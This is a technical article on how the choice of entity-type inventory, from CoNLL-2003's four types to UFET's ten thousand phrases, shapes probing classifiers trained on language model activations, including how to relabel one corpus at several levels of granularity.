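# Coarse and fine-grained entity types as labels for probing language models

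## What an entity-type probe is and what its labels decide

An entity-type probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and predicts what kind of thing a name in the text refers to, such as a person, a city or a company. Researchers use these probes to find out whether a model trained only to predict words also contains information about types, and where in the network that information is. The probe learns from labeled examples, so someone must first choose a list of types. The lists in use range from four types to more than ten thousand.

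A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new vectors, called activations, from those of the previous layer. Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, has sixteen layers, each of which produces a vector of 2,048 numbers per token. Layers mix in information from other tokens, so the vector for "Paris" after a few layers depends on its context. To probe the model, a researcher runs text through it, stores the activations from one layer, and trains a classifier on them. The model is frozen, meaning its weights do not change.

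### The linear probe

The standard form is the one that Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used on image classifiers. For an activation vector h, the probe outputs

softmax(Wh + b)

where W is a matrix of weights, b is a vector with one constant per class, and the softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts W and b to minimise cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probability of the correct class falls. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers, because a probe takes a measurement at one place in the network without influencing it.

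*How to Probe* (2025), which also studies image models, gives W one row for each class and one column for each number in the activation. For a given model, the number of types therefore determines the probe's size. On Llama-3.2-1B, a probe for four types plus "not an entity" has 5 rows and about 10,000 weights, while one for the 10,331 type phrases of the largest scheme would need about 21 million.

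Write w_c for the row that belongs to type c. The probability of that type is

exp(w_c·h + b_c) / Σ_j exp(w_j·h + b_j)

with the sum running over every type j in the inventory. The product w_c·h grows when h moves along w_c and does not change at all when h moves at right angles to it. That is why people read a row as a direction: of the 2,048 dimensions available, it picks out the single line along which the evidence for "person", say, goes up or down. The reading needs one qualification. Adding the same vector to every row raises all the scores equally, and the softmax cancels the change. What the data determine is the difference between rows, such as w_person − w_location, which sets the boundary between those two types. A softmax row for "person" therefore has a meaning only relative to the other types on the list.

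Interest in these directions comes largely from the linear representation hypothesis, which *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) describes as the idea that models encode high-level concepts as linear directions in their activation space. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) defines such a direction through pairs of inputs that differ in only one concept, and treats the linear probe as the usual means of measuring the concept's value. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds the definitions in the literature inconsistent, and recommends that such claims name the model, the location in it, the target feature and the data used for evaluation. For entity types, naming the target feature means naming the whole inventory of types, because a claim such as "the model represents persons linearly" is incomplete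 without the other types that were included.

A successful probe does not show that the model uses the direction the probe finds. Alain and Bengio claim only that their probes measure linear separability, or how well flat boundaries divide the classes. They illustrate the difference between separability and information by comparing a picture of a lion with the picture's raw data. Only the picture would help someone standing near the lion, even though the raw data contains more information.

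### Labels as a hypothesis function

Alain and Bengio mostly probed for the classes their networks had learned to output, though they noted that any other set of labels would do. Entity-type labels nearly always come from outside the model. They can usefully be thought of as the output of a hypothesis function, a term from *DeepBase* (Sellam, Lin and colleagues, 2018), which describes a software system for inspecting neural networks. The user supplies this function, which assigns a value to every symbol of an input. The system runs the same input through the network, records the activation of each hidden unit (one position in the activation vector) at each symbol, and measures how closely the activations agree with the function's values.

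Their running example is a network that completes database queries character by character. To test whether it has learned to detect the keyword SELECT, one writes a function that returns 1 for each of the keyword's six letters and 0 for every other character. One can measure how well a single unit fits by correlating its activation with the function's output. For a group of units, one can use a logistic regression, which is a linear probe with two classes. Its F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) scores the group as a whole, and its coefficients score the individual units.

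An annotated corpus supplies ready-made hypothesis functions. Sellam and colleagues turn each annotation type into a function that returns 1 where the annotation is present and 0 elsewhere, so eighteen entity types yield eighteen functions. These can also be combined into a single function with nineteen values, one for each type plus O, the label for tokens outside any annotated entity. The data files for CoNLL-2003, a shared task whose four-type corpus is still widely used, already have this single-function form. In the example on the organisers' page, CoNLL's *Language-Independent Named Entity Recognition (II)*, each word has its own line with a tag at the end. "U.N." is tagged as an organisation, "official" as O, and "Ekeus" as a person.

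The inventory is the set of values the function can take. If it has no value for "athlete", a tennis player and a prime minister get the same label, and training does not reward the probe for distinguishing them, even if the model represents them very differently. Sellam and colleagues leave the choice of function to the user and describe developing appropriate functions as an open area of research.

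### One sentence under three inventories

The sentence "Serena Williams beat an Italian player in Paris on Sunday" can be labeled using three schemes: CoNLL-2003, the eighteen types of the OntoNotes corpus (OntoNotes-18), and the free-form phrases of ultra-fine entity typing.

| Words | CoNLL-2003 | OntoNotes-18 | Ultra-fine types (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serena Williams | PER (person) | PERSON | person, athlete, tennis player, winner |
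| beat | O | O | no mention |
| an | O | O | part of "an Italian player" |
| Italian | MISC (miscellaneous) | NORP (nationality, religious or political group) | part of "an Italian player" |
| player | O | O | head of "an Italian player": person, athlete, opponent, loser |
| in | O | O | no mention |
| Paris | LOC (location) | GPE (country, city or state) | place, location, city |
| on | O | O | no mention |
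| Sunday | O | DATE | time, day |

The CoNLL column follows the task description. In *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder place adjectives like "Italian" and events such as the 1000 Lakes Rally under MISC, which they acknowledge is a very diverse category. The organisers' page includes times and quantities in its general definition of a named entity, but the task covers only persons, locations, organisations and miscellaneous names, so days of the week get no entity label. In a sample training sentence on Hugging Face, which hosts copies of the data, "Thursday" is tagged O (outside any entity), while "German" and "British" are tagged MISC. "European" in the same sentence is tagged as part of the organisation "European Commission", because CoNLL entities may not overlap.

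The Linguistic Data Consortium's documentation, *OntoNotes Release 5.0*, defines the OntoNotes entity types. It briefly lists eleven types of name and seven types of value, including dates. An older, very similar scheme from the company BBN gives more detail on the cases that matter here. Its guidelines, Brunstein's *Annotation Guidelines for Answer Types* (2002), put adjectives formed from place names under NORP and weekdays under DATE. They also have annotators mark common nouns for people, so "player" would get its own label under the BBN scheme, but it gets none in OntoNotes.

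The phrases in the last column imitate the labels in *Ultra-Fine Entity Typing* (Choi, Levy and colleagues, 2018) but do not come from its dataset. For that dataset, crowd workers read a sentence with one mention marked (a mention is the stretch of text that refers to an entity) and chose phrases for its type from a vocabulary of about ten thousand. Mentions could be names, descriptions or pronouns. The types depend on the sentence. Bill Gates is a "philanthropist" and not an "inventor" in a sentence about him giving money to fight malaria, and "they", in a sentence about people summoned to court, has the labels person, accused, suspect and defendant. "Winner" and "loser" are the sort of label the dataset contains, and a list of names alone would not yield them.

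The columns differ in the names of the types and in which tokens count as part of an entity. CoNLL has four of the ten words inside entities, OntoNotes five, and the ultra-fine scheme seven if one picks out every noun phrase. "Italian" is a miscellaneous name in CoNLL, a nationality in OntoNotes, and one word in a description of a person in the ultra-fine scheme. "Sunday" is labelled O in CoNLL but not in OntoNotes, and "player" is labelled O in both but not in the ultra-fine scheme. "Player" is therefore a negative example for a "person" probe trained on the CoNLL or OntoNotes labels, but a positive example for one trained on the ultra-fine labels.

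The inventory also determines what counts as a test of the result. DeepBase checks a promising set of units by swapping one word for another. The units should react more strongly to swaps that change the hypothesis function's value than to swaps that don't. If "Scandinavia" replaces "Paris" in the example, the activations of a good location detector should hardly change under CoNLL, because both words are locations. Under OntoNotes, the label changes from GPE to LOCATION, the type for places without their own government, so the activations should change markedly.

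### Tokens, spans and overlapping types

So far the probe has given one label to each token. *Embedded Named Entity Recognition using Probing Classifiers* (Popovič and Färber, 2024) shows a problem with this. OntoNotes labels all four words of "New York Film Festival" as an event. A model that processes text from left to right has seen only "New York" when it reaches "York", so the sensible type at that point is GPE. A token probe that predicts GPE there is wrong according to the annotation, even though there may be nothing wrong with the activation.

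Popovič and Färber's results on GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, show how much this matters. Using the type probe's token predictions directly gave an F1 of 71.1% on the CoNLL-2003 validation data and 64.4% on OntoNotes. They then trained a second probe to find the boundaries of each mention from the model's attention weights, which govern how much each token draws on earlier ones, and gave the whole mention the type predicted at its last token. F1 rose to 90.5% and 79.4% because mentions were treated as units, with no improvement in the type probe itself.

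A span probe classifies each mention as a whole. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What Do You Learn from Context?*, give the probe the correct boundaries of a mention, pool the activations inside them into a single vector, and classify that vector. In "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand", the span is "Disney" and the correct label is "Organization". The probe receives only the activations for that word, so any information it has about the rest of the sentence must come through them. The classifier is a two-layer network, so it has no single row of weights per type that could be read as a direction in the model's activation space. It also needs no O class, because every span in the data is an entity.

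Tenney and colleagues also replace the softmax with a sigmoid, which converts each type's score into a probability separately. A softmax makes the probabilities of all types sum to one, which suits an inventory whose types exclude each other but cannot express that Williams is both a person and an athlete. With sigmoids, any number of types can apply. Choi and colleagues, who train a dedicated typing system rather than a probe, assign every type whose probability exceeds one half, or the most likely type if none does.

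The choice between sigmoid and softmax outputs also affects the probe's directions. In a linear probe with sigmoids, each row is a separate yes-or-no classifier that shares no parameters with the others. Sellam and colleagues rely on this when they train many hypotheses in one pass, since minimising the summed loss is equivalent to minimising each loss alone. Adding "athlete" to such a probe need not change the row for "person", provided the same tokens still count as persons. Adding a type to a softmax probe, however, can change every row.

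### Finding mentions and typing them

Named entity recognition, the task for which CoNLL-2003 and OntoNotes were made, combines mention detection, which finds the spans that refer to entities, with entity typing, which assigns a type to each span found. A token probe with an O class does both at once, so its score measures both together. A span probe that is given the boundaries does only typing, which is why Tenney and colleagues warn that their figures are not comparable with those of systems that also have to find the spans.

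*ToMMeR* (Morand, Tomeh and colleagues, 2025) comes close to arguing that the type inventory affects only how mentions are typed, not where their boundaries fall. It calls mention boundaries "fundamentally schema-invariant". Its probe, which has 274,000 parameters and was trained on layer 6 of Llama-3.2-1B, detects mentions without assigning types. Across thirteen benchmarks, the probe found 92.6% of the annotated mentions without any training on those benchmarks. Only 23% of the spans it proposed were in the annotations. But when a language model judged a sample of the proposals, with human judgements used to correct its bias, about 90% turned out to be genuine entities, most of which the benchmarks had left out.

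Their own results weaken the stronger claim, however. The probe learned what counts as a mention from annotations by GPT-3.5, which follow a convention of their own. Its recall fell to 73% on OntoNotes and to 42% on ACE 2005, whose annotators marked pronouns and included the article in "the president", where the probe had learned to mark "president". Models may well represent, in a broad way, what is worth referring to, and Morand and colleagues support this with the agreement they found between probes on quite different models. But the labelling scheme still determines where a mention begins and ends, and whether "Sunday" or "they" counts as one.

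The choice of type inventory therefore shapes a probing experiment before training begins, but we can't determine from the definitions alone how much it affects the results. Does a probe that learns "person" as one of four types find the same direction as one that learns "athlete", "politician" and "artist" separately? How much of a probe's score depends on the model, and how much depends on the number of types and the share of tokens in each? If one paper reports 90% on four types and another reports 60% on a hundred, does the first model in any sense encode more information about entities than the second?

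## The type inventories, from four types to ten thousand

The common type inventories come from work on tasks other than probing. CoNLL-2003 supplied data for a competition between entity taggers, BBN wanted categories for answers to questions, and Choi and colleagues hoped that finer types would help software resolve pronouns such as "he" and "they". Probes that use these inventories as labels inherit design choices made for those tasks, and some of those choices make the results hard to interpret.

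### Four types in CoNLL-2003

The English half of CoNLL-2003 consists of Reuters news stories. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder took the training and development texts from ten days at the end of August 1996 and the test texts from that December. Annotators at the University of Antwerp tagged the names by hand. They mostly followed the rules of the Message Understanding Conferences (MUC), an older series of competitions, and added the MISC category.

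The training set has 946 articles and 203,621 tokens. It contains 7,140 locations, 6,600 persons, 6,321 organisations and 3,438 miscellaneous names. The first three types suit a probe well, since each has thousands of examples and none is much more common than the others.

The members of MISC have nothing in common except that they are names of things other than persons, places or organisations. A linear probe must still find one row of weights that gives both "Italian" and "1000 Lakes Rally" higher scores than the rows for the other classes do. In 2,048 dimensions, training may well find such a row, but there is little reason to think it represents a concept the model has. Since MISC accounts for only about 15% of the training entities, a probe can also score well on average while scoring poorly on MISC.

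The hand-made labels also contain mistakes. Bernier-Colborne and Vajjala (2024), in *Annotation Errors and NER*, cite an earlier check that found 3.76% of CoNLL's entity labels were wrong overall, and 7.45% in the test set. A probe that classified every test-set entity correctly would still lose several points.

### Eighteen types in OntoNotes

OntoNotes-18 keeps persons and organisations, divides places more finely, and replaces MISC with specific types. The table sums up the definitions in LDC's documentation.

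| Type | What it covers |
|---|---|
| **Names** | |
| PERSON | people, including fictional ones |
| NORP | nationalities, religious groups and political groups |
| FACILITY | buildings, airports, highways, bridges |
| ORGANIZATION | companies, agencies, institutions |
| GPE | countries, cities, states |
| LOCATION | other places, such as mountain ranges and bodies of water |
| PRODUCT | vehicles, weapons and foods, but not services |
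| EVENT | named hurricanes, battles, wars, sports events |
| WORK OF ART | titles of books, songs and the like |
| LAW | named documents that have become law |
| LANGUAGE | named languages |
| **Values** | |
| DATE | absolute or relative dates and periods |
| TIME | times shorter than a day |
| PERCENT | percentages |
| MONEY | amounts of money with their unit |
| QUANTITY | measurements, such as weight or distance |
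| ORDINAL | "first", "second" |
| CARDINAL | numerals that fit no other type |

The value types are mostly easy to recognise from their words alone. A percentage contains "%" or "percent", and the list of common ordinals is short. A lexical baseline, which is the same probe trained on non-contextual word embeddings, should do well on these types. A single score over all eighteen types mixes these easy cases with the names, so it makes sense to report the two groups separately, as Bernier-Colborne and Vajjala do for the taggers they test.

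The one-line definitions leave many cases unclear. *Annotation Guidelines for Named Entities* (Maekawa, 2018) adapts the eighteen types for another project with slight changes, and its examples show roughly how to tell the types apart. "French" is always NORP and "France" is always GPE. "City Library" is a facility in "We got out of the City Library" and an organisation in "City Library said that". "Ford" is an organisation in "Ford Taurus", but when someone buys two Fords, the Fords are products.

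A model has to use the rest of the sentence to type the library correctly, but it can separate "French" from "France" just by telling adjectives from nouns. A probe could therefore score well on NORP and GPE by detecting only that difference. Researchers can check for this in OntoNotes because its syntactic annotation gives the part of speech of the same words.

#### Size and errors

According to *Towards Robust Linguistic Analysis Using OntoNotes* (Pradhan, Moschitti and colleagues, 2013), the English name annotation covers 3,637 documents and about two million words. The texts include newswire, magazines, broadcast news, talk shows, telephone calls and web pages. The usual split has 81,828 mentions for training, 11,066 for development and 11,257 for testing.

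The types are very unequal in size. *What do we Really Know about State of the Art NER?* (Vajjala and Balasubramaniam, 2022) lists dates, GPEs, organisations and persons as the four most frequent types, and languages, laws, events and products as the four least frequent. Bernier-Colborne and Vajjala report how their corrections changed the size of eight types, both as a number and as a percentage, and dividing the number by the percentage gives the approximate original counts. The training data has close to 13,000 organisations, 1,500 locations, 970 works of art, 860 facilities, 750 events, 610 products, 300 languages and 280 laws. The remaining ten types have about 64,000 mentions in total. The test data has only 22 languages and 40 laws, so one mistake on a language changes that type's recall by more than four points.

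The research groups that built OntoNotes aimed for at least 90% agreement between annotators on every layer. But annotators did the name layer "in a single pass", according to the project description quoted by Bernier-Colborne and Vajjala. Bernier-Colborne and Vajjala searched the corpus for errors and corrected the boundaries or type of about 8% of mentions. A common error was including "the" at the start of a name. Under the guidelines, annotators should mark only "US" in "the US", but many had marked the whole phrase.

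In the training data, Bernier-Colborne and Vajjala changed only the boundaries of 6,171 mentions, and changed the type of just 546, or 0.7% of the total. Their search was not exhaustive, so the true figure is higher. Still, these errors probably have little effect on a span probe that is given the boundaries of each mention, whereas a token probe has to learn from contradictory examples whether "the" belongs to an entity. The errors are worse in the telephone transcripts, where the labels are completely misaligned with the words in one stretch of more than 5,000 lines and in several other stretches.

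#### The untagged New Testament

OntoNotes also includes about 250,000 words of the New Testament in English. LDC's documentation is inconsistent about this part, with one passage listing names among its annotations and a later one omitting them. Pradhan and colleagues, who defined the standard split, report that it has no name annotation. A Hugging Face user noticed that the distributed data nevertheless labels every word in this part O, even in a sentence that introduces someone as "a man named" followed by his name. The user traced the problem to documents whose identifiers begin with "nt_", which have no name files in the original release.

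This is a nuisance for most tasks but a serious flaw for a token probe. O is supposed to mean that an annotator found no entity, but nobody annotated these documents for entities, so the probe learns from them that a person's name can be a non-entity. Anyone using OntoNotes-18 should leave these documents out.

### Fine-grained schemes

Several groups have tried to divide types such as PERSON further, and they disagree about whether a label should describe the entity in general or its role in a particular sentence.

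BBN's scheme has 29 categories, many of them with subtypes. Five categories come from an earlier entity-detection task and four from MUC. BBN found the rest in the literature on question answering and by examining its own texts, mostly from the Wall Street Journal. The subtypes separate things that OntoNotes-18 merges, such as dates, durations and ages, which it labels DATE. The earlier task counted museums as facilities, but BBN counts them as organisations, so the Louvre would be a positive example for a "facility" probe trained on the earlier labels and a negative one for a probe trained on BBN's.

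#### Types from a knowledge base

FIGER (Ling and Weld, 2012) has 112 types with no hierarchy, taken from Freebase, a large database of facts about entities. *Context-Dependent Fine-Grained Entity Type Tagging* (Gillick, Lazic and colleagues, 2014) explains how FIGER produces labels without annotators. When a word in Wikipedia links to an entity's page, the word receives the types Freebase lists for that entity. A related system, HYENA, does the same with 505 types from another knowledge base, YAGO.

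Taking labels from a knowledge base gives an almost unlimited supply, but the labels don't depend on the sentence. Clint Eastwood has 30 types in YAGO, including actor, medalist, mayor, composer and defender, and all of them are applied to him even in an article about one of his films. Gillick and colleagues compared Freebase's types with those that human annotators had chosen in context. Freebase's types included 80% of the annotators' labels, but the annotators had chosen only half of the types Freebase supplied.

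Whether that is a fault depends on what the probe is for. If a probe recovers "mayor" from Eastwood's name in a film review that doesn't mention he was one, the model must have learned that fact in training. Knowledge-base labels are therefore well suited to testing what a model has stored about an entity, but poorly suited to testing what it extracts from the text.

#### OntoNotes-89

Gillick and colleagues wanted labels that follow from the context. They started from FIGER's types, removed rare and ambiguous ones, added some new ones and arranged the result as a tree. The top level has four types: person, location, organization and other. Below "person" is "artist", and below "artist" is "actor". A finer label always implies the coarser ones above it. The scheme is called OntoNotes-89 because it has 89 types and its text comes from OntoNotes.

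Six annotators labelled each of 77 news documents. They were to choose only types that a reader could deduce from the sentence or perhaps the paragraph, and to use the parent type when in doubt. They could rely on common knowledge, so "San Francisco" is a city even where the text doesn't identify it as one. The mentions include common nouns and pronouns, so some labels depend heavily on context. In a sentence about a hostile "predator" emerging for the advertising firm Saatchi & Saatchi, "predator" has the labels organization/company and "other".

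Gillick and colleagues kept every label that at least two annotators had chosen and discarded about a quarter of the labels as a result. That left 17,704 labels on 12,017 mentions, with 11,909 at the top level, 5,209 at the second and 586 at the third. They then compared the individual annotators with this consensus:

| Level | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (person) | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
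| 2 (artist) | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| 3 (actor) | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

Precision falls slowly with depth, but recall falls fast. Annotators seldom chose a wrong fine type, but they often stopped at a coarser one. If a probe treats every missing label as a negative example, some businesspeople will be negatives for "business" because annotators labeled them only as "person".

The hand-made data has only 586 labels at the third level, so it is better for testing than for training. To get training data, Gillick and colleagues labelled 133,000 other news documents automatically from Freebase and then removed labels that looked irrelevant. This cut the examples from 8.6 million to 5.1 million and raised their classifier's F1 from 62.0% to 70.0%. One of their rules drops sibling types that belong to the same entity. Barack Obama is both a politician and an author in Freebase, so he is usually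 labelled only as a "person", and the classifier learns about politicians from mayors and governors instead. A probe trained on this data would get few fine labels for the most famous people, about whom the model probably encodes the most information.

#### Few-NERD

Ding, Xu and colleagues (2021) also began with FIGER for *FEW-NERD*, but had people label the training data. Their scheme has eight coarse types (person, location, organization, art, building, product, event and miscellaneous) and 66 fine types below them. It covers only names, not dates or numbers. Each name has one fine type, which determines its coarse type.

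Few-NERD's fine types reflect what annotators could reliably tell apart. In trial rounds, annotators had trouble distinguishing countries, provinces and cities from context, so Ding and colleagues merged them into a single GPE type. They also created a "scholar" type because FIGER had no suitable type for the many mathematicians, physicists and biologists they encountered in the data. A model may well distinguish cities from countries, or physicists from biologists, but a probe trained on Few-NERD cannot test for either distinction.

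The dataset contains 188,238 sentences from Wikipedia and about 491,700 entities, an average of about 7,450 per fine type. Two annotators labelled each paragraph independently, and an expert made the final decision. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two annotators beyond chance, was 0.76. The annotators labelled names according to their use, so "London" is labelled as a piece of music in a sentence about an album with that title.

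Ding and colleagues deliberately evened out the types in Few-NERD. They compiled a dictionary of names for each fine type, used it to find paragraphs, and chose 1,000 paragraphs per type. The more even distribution is convenient for training a probe, although GPEs and persons are still the most common types. Because of this selection, type frequencies in Few-NERD differ from those in ordinary text. The selection also relied on names already present in FIGER's automatic labels.

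### Ultra-fine types

UFET, the dataset of Choi and colleagues, uses 10,331 phrases as types. They fall into three groups: 9 general types such as "person" and "event", 121 fine types that correspond to labels in FIGER and OntoNotes-89, and 10,201 ultra-fine types such as "detective", "lawsuit" and "temple". The groups do not form a tree, so the inventory does not link "detective" to "person".

Five crowd workers labelled each of about 6,000 mentions, and each worker had to choose at least one general and two specific types. Choi and colleagues then used WordNet, a dictionary that links words by meaning, to add synonyms and broader terms automatically. Five other workers judged whether each resulting type fitted the mention, and a type stayed if at least three accepted it. Mentions had about five labels on average, nearly four of them ultra-fine.

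Pairs of workers agreed on 85% of these judgements. The corresponding kappa is much less impressive, at 0.47. Kappa is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. With κ = 0.47 and p_o = 0.85, p_e comes out at about 0.72. Workers who answered at random, but said yes and no as often as the real ones, would have agreed on about 72% of the cases. The labels are usable, but the 85% makes them sound more reliable than they are.

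UFET's mentions also differ from those in the other datasets. Under LDC's *English Entities Guidelines* (2005), written for the earlier ACE annotation programme, the same person can be mentioned by a name ("Joe Smith"), a nominal ("the guy wearing a blue shirt") or a pronoun ("he"). In UFET about 40% of mentions are pronouns, 38% are nominals and only 22% are names. The names number roughly 1,300, divided between training, development and test sets of about 2,000 mentions each.

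Pronouns are useful for probing because the word itself carries little information about the entity's type. If a probe finds "defendant" in the activation for "they", the model must have taken that information from elsewhere in the sentence. A nominal mention, by contrast, can include the type as a word. The activation for "chairman" in "the incumbent chairman of the African Union" almost certainly encodes the word "chairman", so a probe that outputs this type may only have identified the word. Results on UFET are hard to interpret unless they are reported separately for each kind of mention.

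Coverage is the other problem. Only about 2,300 of the ultra-fine types occur in the 6,000 hand-labelled examples, so more than three quarters of the vocabulary has no hand-labelled example. To cover more types, Choi and colleagues added automatic labels, including 20 million taken from the head words of noun phrases. In a sample of 100, about 80% of these were correct. For a probe, though, they all have the "chairman" problem, because the label is always a word in the mention. The crowd labels are also incomplete, because Choi and colleagues aimed for correct types and didn't try to collect every type that applies. If someone labelled "detective" isn't also labelled "employee", that is weak evidence that "employee" doesn't fit.

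### Inventories written by language models

Automatic labelling is no longer limited to looking up types in a database. WikiNEuRal, one of the benchmarks Morand and colleagues use, is a corpus in nine languages labelled by combining neural models with the knowledge base BabelNet. People still chose its list of types. For Pile-NER, built in 2023, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to identify entities in passages from the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models, and to generate a type for each without a preset list. This produced about 240,000 entities with some 13,000 different types.

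This takes little effort and provides labels for subjects that no annotation project has covered, such as proteins or software libraries. But the types are whatever phrases the model produced, so "company", "corporation" and "business" can all appear as separate types, and a softmax probe would be penalised for confusing them. Using these labels for probing can also be circular. Language models learn from much the same text, so a probe on one model may reproduce another model's labels only because both models learned the same tendencies.

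### The inventories side by side

| Inventory | Types | Levels | Labels per mention | Mentions | Text | Size | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | 4 | 1 | 1 | names | Reuters news | 35,089 mentions | by hand |
| OntoNotes-18 | 18 | 1 | 1 | names, dates, numbers | news, talk shows, telephone, web | 104,151 mentions | by hand, single pass |
| BBN | 29, with subtypes | 2 | 1 | names, values, some common nouns | Wall Street Journal | about 1 million words | by hand |
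| FIGER | 112 | 1 | 1 or more | names | Wikipedia | not fixed | Freebase |
| OntoNotes-89 | 89 | 3 | about 1.5 | names, nominals, pronouns | OntoNotes news | 12,017 mentions | by hand; Freebase for training data |
| Few-NERD | 8 coarse, 66 fine | 2 | 1 fine type | names | Wikipedia | 491,700 mentions | by hand |
| UFET | 10,331 | 3 groups, no tree | about 5 | names, nominals, pronouns | news, OntoNotes, web | about 6,000 mentions | crowd workers |
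| Pile-NER | about 13,000 | none | usually 1 | whatever the model listed | the Pile | about 240,000 mentions | GPT-3.5 |

The sizes for CoNLL-2003 and OntoNotes-18 are totals across the English training, development and test sets. Ding and colleagues give a larger figure for OntoNotes, 161,800 entities, because they counted all the English data, not just the standard split.

### Two naming traps

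"OntoNotes" can mean the corpus, its original eighteen types, or the 89 types that Gillick and colleagues applied to part of the corpus (OntoNotes-89). Choi and colleagues use the word for both the corpus, from which they took some of their sentences, and OntoNotes-89. When they write that annotators marked about half of the mentions in OntoNotes as "other", they mean OntoNotes-89, since the original eighteen types include no "other". Their finding that four types cover 80% of the examples is also about OntoNotes-89 and does not hold for the original eighteen.

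The label names usually show which inventory is meant. NORP and GPE belong to the eighteen types, and labels with a slash, such as person/artist, belong to the 89. The number of types is a less reliable guide. *Fast and Accurate Entity Recognition with Iterated Dilated Convolutions* (2017) gives OntoNotes nineteen types, apparently because it adds fifteen new ones to CoNLL's four, including MISC, which OntoNotes doesn't have. It also counts 17 possible outputs for CoNLL and 74 for OntoNotes. These figures are easy to mistake for numbers of types, but they are higher because the tagger has separate outputs for different positions within a name.

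The words "coarse" and "fine" can also mislead. Ding and colleagues call datasets with 4 to 18 types coarse-grained, including OntoNotes-18, while the documentation of EvalScope, a tool for evaluating language models, describes the same eighteen types as fine-grained. They are coarse compared with Few-NERD and fine compared with CoNLL. Neither word fits the whole list, because PERSON is as coarse in OntoNotes-18 as it is in CoNLL, while LAW and LANGUAGE are narrow. Readers therefore learn very little from a result for "fine-grained types" unless the paper also lists the types.

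Different names for the same type cause less trouble. *OpenNER 1.0* (2024), which brings together datasets in more than fifty languages, maps seven labels, including "PER", "Person", "pers" and "NEP", to a single PER. This makes the files compatible, but the annotators followed different rules, so a museum will still be a facility in one dataset and an organisation in another.

### What speaks for each as a probing label

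CoNLL-2003 is the natural dataset for trying out a method because its three main types are clear and appear in similar numbers, and many earlier results are available for comparison. Its weakness is the fourth type, MISC, which is best reported separately or left out of any claim about directions.

OntoNotes-18 is the better choice for testing whether a model distinguishes between kinds of things, such as countries and mountain ranges. It offers varied text and thousands of examples of the common types, but its rare types allow only rough conclusions. BBN's labels are worth the effort mainly for someone who needs one of its subtypes, or who wants to include common nouns such as "player" without moving to thousands of types.

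Few-NERD is the strongest candidate for fine types of names. It is the only fine-grained scheme here with hundreds of thousands of hand-labelled mentions. Each fine type has exactly one parent, so a researcher can train a coarse and a fine probe on the same tokens. Each mention has only one label, which suits a softmax but means that someone described in a sentence as both an athlete and a politician can't be labelled as both.

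FIGER's labels suit the narrower question of what information a model has stored about well-known entities. OntoNotes-89 suits the question of what type information the model gets from context, though mostly as a test set. UFET's labels depend even more on context, and its pronouns make it the most demanding test of whether a word's representation includes type information from the surrounding words. UFET has so few examples per type that probing for a few dozen of its frequent phrases makes more sense than probing for all ten thousand. Labels generated by a language model are a reasonable last resort when no existing inventory contains the distinction of interest, provided that people check a sample and merge the synonyms before training.

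## Relabelling the same text at several levels and training on a type hierarchy

Suppose one probe scores 90% on CoNLL-2003 and another scores 75% on OntoNotes-18. The CoNLL text is Reuters stories from 1996, while OntoNotes includes telephone calls and web pages as well as news. OntoNotes also treats dates and numbers as entities, which CoNLL labels O. Any of these differences could explain the 15-point gap, so we can learn almost nothing from it about the effect of using eighteen types instead of four. A test of granularity has to keep the text, marked spans, model, layer and train/test split the same, and change only the labels.

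The simplest way to label the same text at several levels is to take a corpus with fine labels and merge them into coarser ones. In Few-NERD and OntoNotes-89, every fine type already has a parent, so "person/artist/actor" can become "person/artist" or "person". For two type inventories from different projects, someone has to write the child-to-parent table and check it. To check it, one relabels every mention using the table, keeps the mention boundaries unchanged, and counts how often mentions of each fine type carry each coarse label in an annotation made independently of the table. One then reads each mention where the table and that annotation disagree.

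Text with two independent annotations is rare. Lee, Oh and Jung (2023), in *Enhancing Low-resource Fine-grained Named Entity Recognition by Leveraging Coarse-grained Datasets*, get round this by training a tagger on the coarse corpus and running it on the fine one. If C(f,c) is the number of tokens with fine label f to which the tagger gives coarse label c, then

M(f,c) = C(f,c) / Σ_k C(f,k)

is the share of type f that falls under c. A row with almost everything in one column supports the table. If 60% of facilities came out as locations, 25% as organisations and the rest as O (invented figures), the entry for facilities would need a closer look. The tagger makes mistakes of its own, especially on text unlike its training data, so a disagreement is only a reason to look. For a type with a few hundred mentions, labelling a sample by hand under the coarse rules is probably quicker, and more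 trustworthy.

### Converting OntoNotes-18 to the four CoNLL types

| OntoNotes-18 | CoNLL label | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| PERSON | PER | very little |
| ORGANIZATION | ORG | very little |
| GPE | LOC | governments and peoples become locations |
| LOCATION | LOC | nothing |
| FACILITY | LOC, or ORG | whether the name refers to a building or to the body that runs it |
| NORP | MISC | "Democrats" is close to the name of a party, which is ORG |
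| LANGUAGE | MISC | "French" the language joins "French" the nationality |
| EVENT | MISC | place names inside the name of the event |
| WORK OF ART | MISC | names inside titles |
| LAW | MISC | names inside titles |
| PRODUCT | MISC | the maker's name inside the product's name |
| DATE, TIME, PERCENT, MONEY, QUANTITY, ORDINAL, CARDINAL | O | positive examples become negative ones |

The first two rows are straightforward, but the third combines names used in different roles. Under the University of Pennsylvania's *GPE Guidelines* (2005), written for the ACE programme, annotators record the role that a country's name plays in each sentence. France is an organisation when it signs a treaty with Germany, a group of people when it "vacations in August", a location when world leaders meet there, and a GPE proper when it produces better wine than New Jersey. OntoNotes labels all four uses GPE,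 and the conversion changes them to LOC. The "location" row of a converted probe therefore has to give a higher score than the "organisation" row even when the name refers to a government signing a treaty. LDC's *EDT Guidelines V2 5 1*, also from that line of work, keep GPEs, landmasses and buildings as separate types. A researcher who merges them should at least check whether the errors on LOC come mainly from countries acting as governments.

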